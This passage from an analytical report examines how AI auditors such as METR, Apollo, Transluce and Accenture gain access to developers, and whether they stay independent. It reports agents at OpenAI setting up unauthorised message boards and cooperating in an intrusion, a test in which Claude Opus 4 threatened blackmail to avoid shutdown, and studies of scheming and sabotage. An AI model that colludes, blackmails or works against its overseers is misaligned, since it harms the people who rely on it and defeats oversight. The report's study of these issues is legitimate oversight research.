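The investigators couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to request data and then ask staff what it was. The original plan was a single two-day visit, for which OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts. On a second visit, the investigators learned that OpenAI had picked these by searching for signs of the intrusion, a method likely to miss agents that had cooperated in other ways. For a third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen because the agents had used the main message board. METR then took 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. It estimated that the agents in its transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, but the transcripts recorded only a little over 90% of it because many had gaps.

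The auditors also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers. Several said the models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May. One said OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they followed one another's requests. METR mentioned both remarks in its report, but investigating the training was outside the agreed scope, so the auditors could not develop what staff had helped them notice into a finding.

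Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for the investigation. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, Hindustan Times' republication of a *Wall Street Journal* article, reports disagreement inside OpenAI over how much METR should see. Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep the company's intellectual property from outsiders. Korbak says he had warned colleagues that METR would get too little access. An auditor with no legal power to demand documents benefits from an insider who will argue for handing them over.

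### The dismissals and OpenAI's reply

On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. This was a sensitive subject because many models write out their reasoning as they work, and safety researchers read it to catch misbehaviour. Korbak and his colleagues Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang had warned inside OpenAI about designs that would make models harder to understand.

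OpenAI opened an investigation into the leak. Its security staff called in the three researchers and others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see chats with him on the messaging app Signal. Some of the researchers had set those messages to disappear. A week later OpenAI dismissed all three, in separate meetings held at the same time. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information, and METR has since hired him.

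Korbak says OpenAI told him, without putting it in writing, that it dismissed him because of how he had communicated with METR. In a post printed by The Indian Express (2026), he wrote that "talking to METR was my job." He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

Balesni was told he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. He had been promoting a proposal that developers agree not to build models whose reasoning people can't read, and Greenblatt had drafted a similar one. Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to discuss the subject with Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sharing his text.

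Wang says OpenAI told her she was dismissed for accessing an executive's e-mail, a reason unrelated to auditors. By her account, which Financial Express reports, the company had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. She says she opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive at once.

On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees. They asked the company to keep its promise to bring in outside auditors, to preserve its ability to monitor models, and to let its researchers talk openly with others in the field. They also wanted written rules for working with outside organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they denied being the source of the story in The Information and said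 they had discussed their outside contacts with board members and senior executives.

OpenAI replied the next day that it agreed with the recommendations but stood by the dismissals. It said the three had broken "clear policies on handling sensitive information", that its investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond anything in their letter, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It told NPR that the three had violated policies more than once. A spokeswoman told the *Journal* that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said that Wang's access to the inbox was not in itself a problem, which makes it harder to tell what OpenAI objected to in Wang's case.

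### Agreement, dispute and missing evidence

Both sides agree that OpenAI dismissed the three researchers after a leak inquiry, that Korbak had a formal role in the METR investigation, and that some of the contact with Greenblatt was on Signal. They disagree about whether any confidential information reached someone who shouldn't have had it, whether the rules were clear, and why OpenAI dismissed the researchers.

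In its public statements OpenAI did not describe the information, name the policies or explain the further breach of trust. It said it generally keeps employment matters private, which is normal for an employer and may protect the people concerned. But outsiders have only a detailed account from three people and a vague one from the company, and both sides have an equally obvious interest. The disappearing messages don't settle much either, because a leaker would use them but Korbak says they are also a basic security practice across Silicon Valley.

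The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, largely because of OpenAI's record. Leopold Aschenbrenner, an earlier OpenAI researcher, says the company dismissed him on a pretext after he took security concerns to the board. That record explains why people are suspicious, but it isn't evidence about what was on the three phones.

### Confidentiality and the duty to inform an auditor

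The dispute could have happened without either side lying, because two professional norms conflict here. Employees owe their company confidentiality, and engineers take that seriously in a business where a single design idea may be worth billions of dollars. But someone assigned to help an auditor should also be candid and volunteer documents the auditor doesn't know to ask for.

Financial auditing has had decades to reconcile disclosure to auditors with confidentiality. Managers confirm in a signed letter that they have given the auditor all relevant information, and American law forbids officers of a listed company to mislead its auditor. The auditor, in turn, must keep the client's information confidential. AI evaluators have no settled equivalent. The researchers' letter says that OpenAI was still developing its internal policies during the investigation, and that Korbak thought he was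 building trust with the evaluators within the norms at the time. A security officer could regard his informal chats with them as an unapproved channel.

Greenblatt's two roles made it harder to tell an authorised message from a breach. He was an investigator under contract to METR, able to read raw transcripts that OpenAI showed to hardly any outsiders, and also an independent researcher campaigning on how OpenAI and its rivals should design their models. A message to him might have been authorised if it concerned the transcripts but a breach if it concerned model design.

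Enforcing confidentiality can also help auditors. A developer that expects secrets to leak whenever outsiders are in the building will let fewer of them in. So if OpenAI did find a serious leak, dismissing those responsible may have protected the kind of access METR had. A clear rule about what employees may share would serve both confidentiality and auditing. In October Anthropic told its employees that they should share information with METR, except for certain categories, including the design of its models.

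### How fear reduces what auditors notice

Whatever OpenAI's reasons were, its remaining staff have to decide how freely to talk to the next auditor. An invented example shows what is at stake. Suppose five employees know of a problem that doesn't appear in the records, and each independently has a 30% chance of mentioning it to an auditor. Then

chance that the auditor hears of it = 1 − (1 − 0.3)⁵ = 83%

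If fear cuts each employee's chance of reporting a problem to 5%, the auditor hears of it only 23% of the time. Even an auditor with public funding, complete job security and no redactions to fear would miss most of these problems because nobody would tell her about them. Boeing's regulator similarly approved the 737 MAX without learning how slowly a test pilot had reacted in the simulator. A single dismissal can also frighten many people at once, so having more employees who know of a problem offers less protection than the formula suggests.

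Uncertainty probably makes this worse. If employees knew that the three had passed on a secret design, those who didn't intend to do the same could carry on as before. Because they don't know what the three were dismissed for, the safest course is to tell the auditor only what the auditor asks for. An employee who volunteers a fact to an outsider gains little for her career and may lose her job, while the benefit goes to the public.

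The evidence that this is happening is thin. Korbak told the *Journal* that former colleagues were afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. Mowshowitz said that current staff had not commented publicly. Their silence could mean fear, agreement with the company or ordinary discretion. OpenAI says many of its researchers work productively with outside safety organisations. An anonymous staff survey would help, as would comparing how often employees brought problems to assessors without being asked before and after October.

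### What the law protected

OpenAI is based in San Francisco, so the most relevant law is probably California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. It protects employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They are protected when they report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the Act. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons.

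But the Act protects only reports to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. It doesn't mention private auditors. Warnings that Korbak or Balesni gave their superiors might therefore qualify if the danger they described was serious and specific enough, but their messages to Greenblatt probably would not. Carmen Segarra's case against the New York Fed failed because of a similar gap. The law in her case protected reports of legal violations, and she had relied on an advisory letter.

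No lawsuit by the three researchers appears to be public, and a court hearing one would have to see the evidence that OpenAI has kept private.

### Questions from Congress and contracts with assessors

On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asking him to promise not to dismiss employees who share safety information (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). They also asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why it was a reason for dismissal, and set a deadline of 13 November. A letter from individual members has no legal force, so OpenAI was free to decline.

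The letter also says, citing *The New York Times*, that two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. If that is right, people inside OpenAI had noticed a weakness that METR could not have assessed in its report, because the effectiveness of safeguards was out of scope.

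Korbak and Balesni had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to drop METR. Instead, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with METR and three other outside assessors, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the arrangement falls short of Altman's September pledge to give outsiders the same access as employees. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of on-site work reviewing how well the company's own tests capture behaviour such as deception.

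An Apollo team of six will spend four months inside OpenAI, studying whether models could secretly work against their developers. Under its agreement, Apollo may not publish information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule is sensible because one employee's remark over lunch may be wrong, and Apollo can still use a remark to decide which records to request. But to ask for confirmation, Apollo has to tell OpenAI what it heard, which may identify the speaker if only a few people could have known it.

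## Who appoints, pays and may silence an AI auditor

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI is one of several that followed a September 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He proposed that developers take in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. Altman promised the same at OpenAI. Developers and auditors have since had to write down who chooses the auditor, who pays her, what she may see and who can cut her report. Each rule changes some of the four steps between a problem and a published challenge, and rests on an assumption about why auditors stay silent.

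### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, CNA reports. METR holds the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing, according to a Reuters story carried by NDTV.

| Tier | What the evaluator sees | Who controls publication | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Material for a narrow investigation | Anthropic must approve the report | SecureBio |
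| Second | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic may redact, and the evaluator may publicly challenge the cuts | None named |
| Third | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams see | Similar to the second tier | METR |

The tiers differ most in their rules on publication. If a report needs the developer's approval, the developer can suppress all of it, and an evaluator who expects this may write a milder report. If the developer can only redact, it can still remove evidence, but METR may tell readers that it disagrees with a redaction. These rules address the developer's motives for silencing an auditor, so they would help even if the auditor weren't worried about her income.

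Anthropic gave up some control to reach these terms. A few days earlier, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared exposing trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open. METR's heavily redacted November assessment doesn't show how the new rule works, because METR began the assessment in August, apparently under older terms.

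METR still has no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. The exclusion of architecture could matter a good deal, because the researchers whom OpenAI dismissed had warned about model designs that make a system's reasoning harder to read. An evaluator who can't see the design may not notice such a problem until it shows in the model's behaviour. One of Reuters' sources called this a key sticking point, since an evaluator may need the information a developer most wants to protect.

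SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and broader publication rights after the review. This is a sensible way to build trust with a new partner, but it also means that the company under review will decide whether to expand the reviewer's role after reading the review. That creates the kind of pressure the career-incentive account describes, even if Anthropic pays SecureBio nothing.

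### Resident examiners without a regulator

UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement to that of resident bank examiners. The comparison fits best at the first step, because METR's staff, like the examiners, depend on employees to mention what the documents leave out.

Comparing METR to a bank examiner overstates METR's power over Anthropic. A bank can't decline to have an examiner or ignore her formal findings, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation and can only publish and persuade. The comparison also understates METR's ability to inform everyone else, because METR writes for the public while examiners report in confidence.

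The number of auditors matters too. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He points out that large banks get whole teams, rotating staff and decades of examined process, and expects METR's staff to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Krell sells security services, so he has a reason to think companies need more auditors, but a calculation with invented figures supports his point. If 1,000 relevant documents appear each week and each of six people can read 50 of them properly, the team reads 300 and has no time left for its own tests. METR can get through more by using AI models to read for it, as it did at OpenAI, but then its findings depend partly on the judgement of the kind of system it is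 assessing.

### An evaluator who is also a business partner

Four weeks before the METR announcement, Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture is to attack Anthropic's newest models to find flaws, assess whether the models behave as intended and test their safeguards. Stanciuc (2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*) reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years and that Anthropic will fund the work directly. In the same announcement, Anthropic said the money should come from pooled or government sources instead, but that neither exists yet.

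Accenture also does a lot of other business with Anthropic. It is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic (2025) had already announced a joint business group with Accenture and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude. If an evaluation damaged Claude's reputation, Accenture would find it harder to sell services built on Claude.

By DeAngelo's reasoning, Accenture might still be a good choice. Even if Anthropic paid its whole billion to Accenture in fees, that would be $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. A company of that size has far more to lose from a scandal than from angering one client. But Enron was also a small client for Arthur Andersen as a whole, even though it was vital to the partner in charge. It matters more whether the Accenture managers who run the evaluation also answer for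 sales of Claude, and whether Anthropic can ask for someone else to run it.

Accenture's stake in Claude could also make it more careful. Accenture uses the models in its work for customers and would suffer if they failed, much as a clothing brand suffers when journalists find locked exits at a supplier's factory. That gives it a reason to look for flaws and tell Anthropic about them, but much less reason to tell the public.

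Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that evaluators must be independent of the developer, for example by not holding its shares or taking its funding. Accenture would not meet that condition if Anthropic applied it to every evaluator.

### Donors in place of clients

METR relies on donations. In August 2026 it said it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. That is well over a hundred times the value of the free model use it accepted for the Hugging Face investigation, so no developer could do METR much harm by withdrawing a subsidy.

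Donations address the career-incentive account's main worry at the reporting step, but they don't remove every incentive. People who give to METR probably think that advanced AI is dangerous, and a long run of reassuring reports might make them doubt that their money is needed. METR has nonetheless agreed with most of Anthropic's risk ratings, which counts against a strong effect of this kind. A nonprofit also has to show donors that it gets access to important models, so it still has a reason to keep developers' goodwill, even if its donors are generous.

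### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI began by publishing four areas and seven principles on 22 September, which Constantin (2026) describes in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. One principle gives OpenAI time to fix what an assessor finds before the assessor publishes it. Security researchers commonly accept such delays because announcing an open flaw helps attackers. But by the time the public reads about the problem, the company can already say it has dealt with it.

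The agreements with the four assessors followed in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes sections on disputes, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication, so the company has at least treated these as matters for written rules. The terms vary between assessors:

| Assessor | What it may examine | Limits on what it publishes |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Four agreed claims about whether models work against their developers, for specific models and periods | OpenAI may remove confidential evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
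| Transluce | A selection of OpenAI's own alignment tests and a handful of models, for six weeks from early December | OpenAI may request cuts to non-public information; nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and, under a preliminary agreement, its monitoring | Not set out in the announcement's account of METR's role |
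| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Its main readers are OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish |

Apollo's four claims are unusually well defined: that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests don't elicit it, that models haven't attempted it in internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. A list like this makes it easier for an assessor to decide what counts as a finding, because a single successful attempt during internal use would contradict the third claim. But a serious problem outside the four claims has no obvious place in the report. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work publicly essential to the deal. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's promise to list the questions it couldn't assess.

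The tightest restrictions limit what evaluators can notice. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI selects which employees Apollo may talk to, although Apollo can propose others. If an employee outside that group approaches the evaluators, the evaluators have to bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees show an evaluator what she is missing, and that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

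Suppose OpenAI has approved a tenth of its staff for such a list, chosen without regard to what they know, and five employees know of a problem. The chance that at least one of the five is on the list is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. It would be higher if OpenAI picked the people closest to the work, and lower if it avoided its critics. An employee who isn't on the list has to tell the company that she wants to talk, which few will do so soon after the dismissals.

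Transluce doesn't accept payment, though OpenAI covers its computing costs and had to approve the staff Transluce sends. Transluce can examine at least one model that exists only inside OpenAI, but its public report can't include those results, even if they show that the model is dangerous. The full report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can raise concerns directly with the committee. Enron's audit committee had no such protection when its auditors withheld their experts' objections from it. Transluce also promises to report which access it requested and what OpenAI declined, which helps outsiders tell whether it found no problems or was prevented from looking for them.

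Mowshowitz observes that Goodfire looks more like a contractor than an auditor. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down. A possible buyer can influence a small company much as a possible employer can influence an official, and the sum is far larger than any fee. Goodfire's refusal is some evidence that its founders put other things ahead of money.

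Like Mowshowitz, Mother Jones finds the access too narrow. Its article *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points to a footnote in which OpenAI admits that METR's scope is narrower than METR had proposed. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but OpenAI wrote the footnote, and Transluce also says its own access isn't comparable to an employee's. OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Transluce and OpenAI plan to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027.

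### The evaluators' own conditions

The evaluators had already proposed some standards. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) is an open letter of 18 September, the day on which Anthropic announced its deal with Accenture. More than 100 people signed it, among them the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Several signatories run or work for evaluation organisations and would gain from a rule that every developer must host them. The letter sets five conditions, which affect different steps:

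| Condition | Main step affected | Why it assumes auditors stay silent |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators keep editorial control, do no other significant business with the developer and take no reward that depends on their findings | Reporting | Career incentives |
| Developers embed several organisations with different expertise, which may publish their disagreements | Noticing and classing | Professional norms and gaps in knowledge |
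| Evaluators publish methods, findings and terms, and can speak to the board unfiltered | Publication | The developer's power over the report |
| Developers may not retaliate, and funding continues after an unflattering report | Reporting | Career incentives |
| Access equals that of senior staff who do similar risk assessments, including private talks with employees | Noticing | Lack of information |

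Accenture's commercial ties to Anthropic clearly conflict with the first condition, and OpenAI's list of approved employees is hard to reconcile with the last. The third condition allows time-limited redactions to protect critical interests in intellectual property, security and public safety. Anthropic used such reasons to defend its cuts to METR's November assessment, so a developer could comply with the wording of this condition and still remove the evidence readers most need.

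The letter names AEF-1, the Forum's standard of minimum operating conditions, as one way to turn such principles into fixed terms. METR, Transluce and SecureBio adopted it early. Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI, which makes assessments easier to compare. Evaluators also have a stronger negotiating position when they can say that a clause breaks a published standard than when they are asking for a favour.

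In January 2026 a group of researchers proposed a scale to go with conditions of this kind. They want auditors to use secure access to non-public information to verify developers' safety and security claims, and to judge developers' practices against relevant standards. Their four "AI Assurance Levels" run from a time-limited audit of a system to continuous verification that would hold up even if someone tried to deceive the auditor. A level describes how thoroughly the auditor could investigate and how well she could resist deception, not how safe the model is, so a dangerous model could still have been audited at the highest level.

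Such a label would help readers interpret a clean report, because they would know that the auditor in a low-level audit may have lacked the access needed to find problems. But developers would prefer to advertise a high level, so it matters who assigns it. If auditors rate their own audits, or clients can shop around for a generous grader, the ratings will be subject to the same pressures as the audits.

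### What evidence makes a finding valid

Neither the letter nor the assurance levels settle whether a model's bad behaviour in an artificial test is a proper finding. Evaluators disagree about this, most sharply over tests for whether a model is scheming, or secretly working against the people who use or train it. In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute criticised much of the research on scheming. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* quotes the institute's complaints that many studies "hinge on anecdotal evidence" and lack hypotheses and control conditions. The institute compared the research with work in the 1970s in which excited researchers overinterpreted apes' use of sign language.

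One of the disputed tests came from Anthropic. Researchers gave models a fictional user's e-mails, which showed that he planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose him. Most news coverage left out that the researchers had repeatedly tried to get a model to blackmail the user and had closed off other ways for it to respond. Aengus Lynch, who led the study, said they had wanted a demonstration as shockingly harmful as possible, to educate people about the risks. David Sacks, then Donald Trump's AI adviser, called the methodology of such tests flawed and designed to grab headlines.

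Much of this disagreement disappears once an evaluator states the claim she is testing. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model sabotages its task in 12 of 100 runs when it reads that it will be shut down, and in 10 of 100 when it doesn't. These results are poor evidence that the threat of shutdown causes sabotage, because a gap of 2 runs could easily be chance, but they are very strong evidence against a developer's claim that the model doesn't sabotage its tasks. Testing the causal claim requires a control condition, which hardly matters for testing the developer's claim. In its advice on third-party evaluations, OpenAI similarly says the most useful reports specify which claim the test was designed to examine.

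Stricter rules of evidence would stop evaluators from publishing anecdotes as discoveries and make it harder for a developer to dismiss a careful finding. But they would also require stronger evidence when findings are classed, which may suit a scientific journal better than a safety review. Before the Challenger launch, Boisjoly had no adequate statistics on cold seals, only photographs of soot and a few laboratory tests. If auditors record only statistically robust findings, they will miss some early warnings, however honest they are.

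### The case for a licence

Some advocates of AI auditing want a licensed profession like accountancy. A licensed auditor can lose her licence as well as a client, which changes her incentives to report. The training and examinations required for the licence also change what she notices and what she regards as a defect. If she refuses to sign, she can tell the client that she would lose her licence by signing, which is a stronger reason than a personal objection.

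Arthur Andersen's partners all belonged to a licensed profession. Its rules let them classify Enron's uncorrected errors as immaterial, and the Texas accountancy board later revoked the licence of Carl Bass, who had objected to other parts of Enron's accounting. By Stigler's argument, a profession that controls its own licences can also use them to keep competitors out. It is also early to license AI auditors, because an examining board needs agreed methods to test people on, and evaluators still disagree about what a control condition is for. A register with disclosure rules and a way to report misconduct could come first, and would do less damage if the methods turn out to be wrong.

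### Paying auditors to catch unsafe developers

One way to discourage low-effort audits is to reward auditors for each unsafe developer they catch. Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han examined that idea in "Both Eyes Open" (2023). They modelled a market in which the government sets safety targets and AI companies buy oversight from private regulators, which this report calls auditors because they have no legal power of their own. The model uses evolutionary game theory, in which strategies that earn more spread because players copy them.

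The paper compares two ways for the government to pay auditors. A "bounty incentive" rewards them only when they catch unsafe behaviour. A "vigilant incentive" rewards them unless the government finds that they missed unsafe behaviour they should have caught. In a simplified example with invented numbers, the reward is $100,000 and a careful audit costs $30,000. A careful auditor always catches unsafe behaviour, a careless one never does, and the government later discovers every miss.

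| Developer's behaviour | Bounty, careful auditor | Bounty, careless auditor | Vigilant, careful auditor | Vigilant, careless auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always unsafe | $70,000 | $0 | $70,000 | $0 |
| Always safe | −$30,000 | $0 | $70,000 | $100,000 |
| Safe only if the auditor is careful | −$30,000 | $0 | $70,000 | $0 |

The paper's conclusion depends on the last row. A developer learns how carefully its auditor checks and behaves accordingly. Under a bounty, the careful auditor then has nothing to find and loses money, while the careless one loses nothing, so auditors stop investing in better tests and developers become less safe. The vigilant scheme instead pays the careful auditor $70,000 for keeping the developer honest and pays the careless one nothing.

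The vigilant scheme also has weaknesses. When every developer is safe regardless, a careless auditor earns more than a careful one, so auditors may become less careful until some developer takes advantage. The scheme also needs someone to discover the misses. If a miss is discovered with probability m, a careless auditor facing the developer in the last row expects 100,000 × (1 − m). A careful audit pays better only if m is above 30%, which is the cost of the audit divided by the reward. With AI, waiting for an accident to reveal the miss would defeat the purpose of the audit, so a government would have to send a second team to repeat some of the tests.

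### Accuracy and results

A bounty violates the Forum's ban on rewards that depend on findings, and the ban addresses a real danger. An auditor paid $100,000 for reporting that a model is unsafe profits even if the report is false, unless somebody checks it. A developer that quietly gives more work to auditors who report reassuring findings creates the opposite bias.

Pay for accuracy differs from pay that depends on what the auditor finds, although a carelessly worded ban could prohibit both. In Gujarat, an auditor's pay depended on how well her readings matched the backchecks, and she earned no more for reporting a dirty plant than a clean one. The vigilant incentive is similar, since an auditor who correctly reports that a developer is safe keeps her reward.

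Accuracy pay can also cover judgements of probability. Suppose an auditor states the chance, p, that a second team will break a safeguard within a month. Her fee is

fee = fixed amount − 100,000 × (outcome − p)²

where the outcome is 1 if the team succeeds and 0 if it fails. If she believes the chance is 30% and says so, she expects to lose $21,000 on average (0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21). If she says 10% to please the developer, or 50% to sound vigilant, she expects to lose $25,000. Her honest belief is always the best answer.

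But lowering her answer to 10% costs her only $4,000 here, so she would still have good reason to do it if the developer could drop her from work worth $1 million for giving her real estimate. Accuracy pay therefore has to come with rules on who appoints and removes the auditor, as it did in Gujarat. It also needs an outcome that someone can observe in time. A second team can retest a safeguard next month, but no one can score an auditor on whether a model had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. The two teams also have to agree on what counts as a broken safeguard, so the method depends on standards that evaluators have yet to settle.

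### Pooled money and insurers

Anthropic says it would prefer pooled funding, which would break the direct link between a client and a fee. How well it works depends on who runs the pool. If six developers contributed equally and governed it together, an auditor who angered one of them would risk only a sixth of her income. But all six would benefit from lenient audits, and they might agree on a modest budget and a narrow scope without any of them pressuring an auditor. A pool controlled by a government or an independent board avoids this problem, but the developer would still control access to its building, documents and staff unless the law required otherwise.

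Rune Kvist, Rajiv Dattani and Brandon Wang argue in "Underwriting Superintelligence" (2025) that insurers would have a reason to set sound standards for AI and check properly that they are met, because insurers must pay for the damage. They compare this to insurers' past support for fire safety and crash tests for cars. Kvist and Dattani founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells audits and insurance for AI systems, and Dattani also signed the Forum's letter.

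In another invented example, a policy pays $500 million and the chance of a claim is 2% a year, so the insurer has to charge at least $10 million a year to break even. If a lenient auditor puts the chance at 0.5%, the insurer charges $2.5 million and loses $7.5 million a year on average. If the auditor exaggerates the risk, the insurer charges too much and loses the customer, so it wants an accurate estimate.

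The insurer's financial interest stops at the policy limit. In a disaster that costs $100 billion, it would pay 0.5% of the damage. It cares whether the disaster happens but hardly cares whether the cost is $1 billion or $100 billion, so it would rather pay auditors to prevent frequent, moderate losses than the rare catastrophes that METR and Apollo study. Insurers also don't need to publish what auditors find. They can respond by raising the premium or excluding the risk from the policy, which may discipline the developer but tells outsiders very little.

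### What the law requires

So far, American developers have accepted most of these auditors voluntarily. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a White House accord on 29 September promising independent assessment. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI says its November agreements support its commitment under the accord to independent assessments of its safety controls. No court can enforce the accord, so a developer that picked a deferential assessor would risk embarrassment but no penalty. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI cited the accord but not Altman's earlier, stronger pledge.

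California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI developers, taking into account each body's independence from the industry. Certified developers would have gained some protection from lawsuits over injuries and damage. This would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification, and certifiers a strong reason to be lenient unless the attorney general was willing to withdraw their designation. The bill therefore relied on the attorney general to oversee the certifiers, much as the PCAOB oversees financial auditors.

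AB 1405, in its 2025 form, would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would also have collected reports of misconduct. Such a register makes it harder for an auditor with a bad record to find new clients who don't know about it. Like DeAngelo's argument, it relies on reputation, and it does not specify what a competent AI audit has to contain.

California also sued OpenAI in November 2026. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. A state that sues can demand documents that an invited assessor can only request. The case may also make developers warier of assessors, because a candid report could become evidence against the company that invited them. That could include the unredacted version that Transluce gives to OpenAI's board committee.
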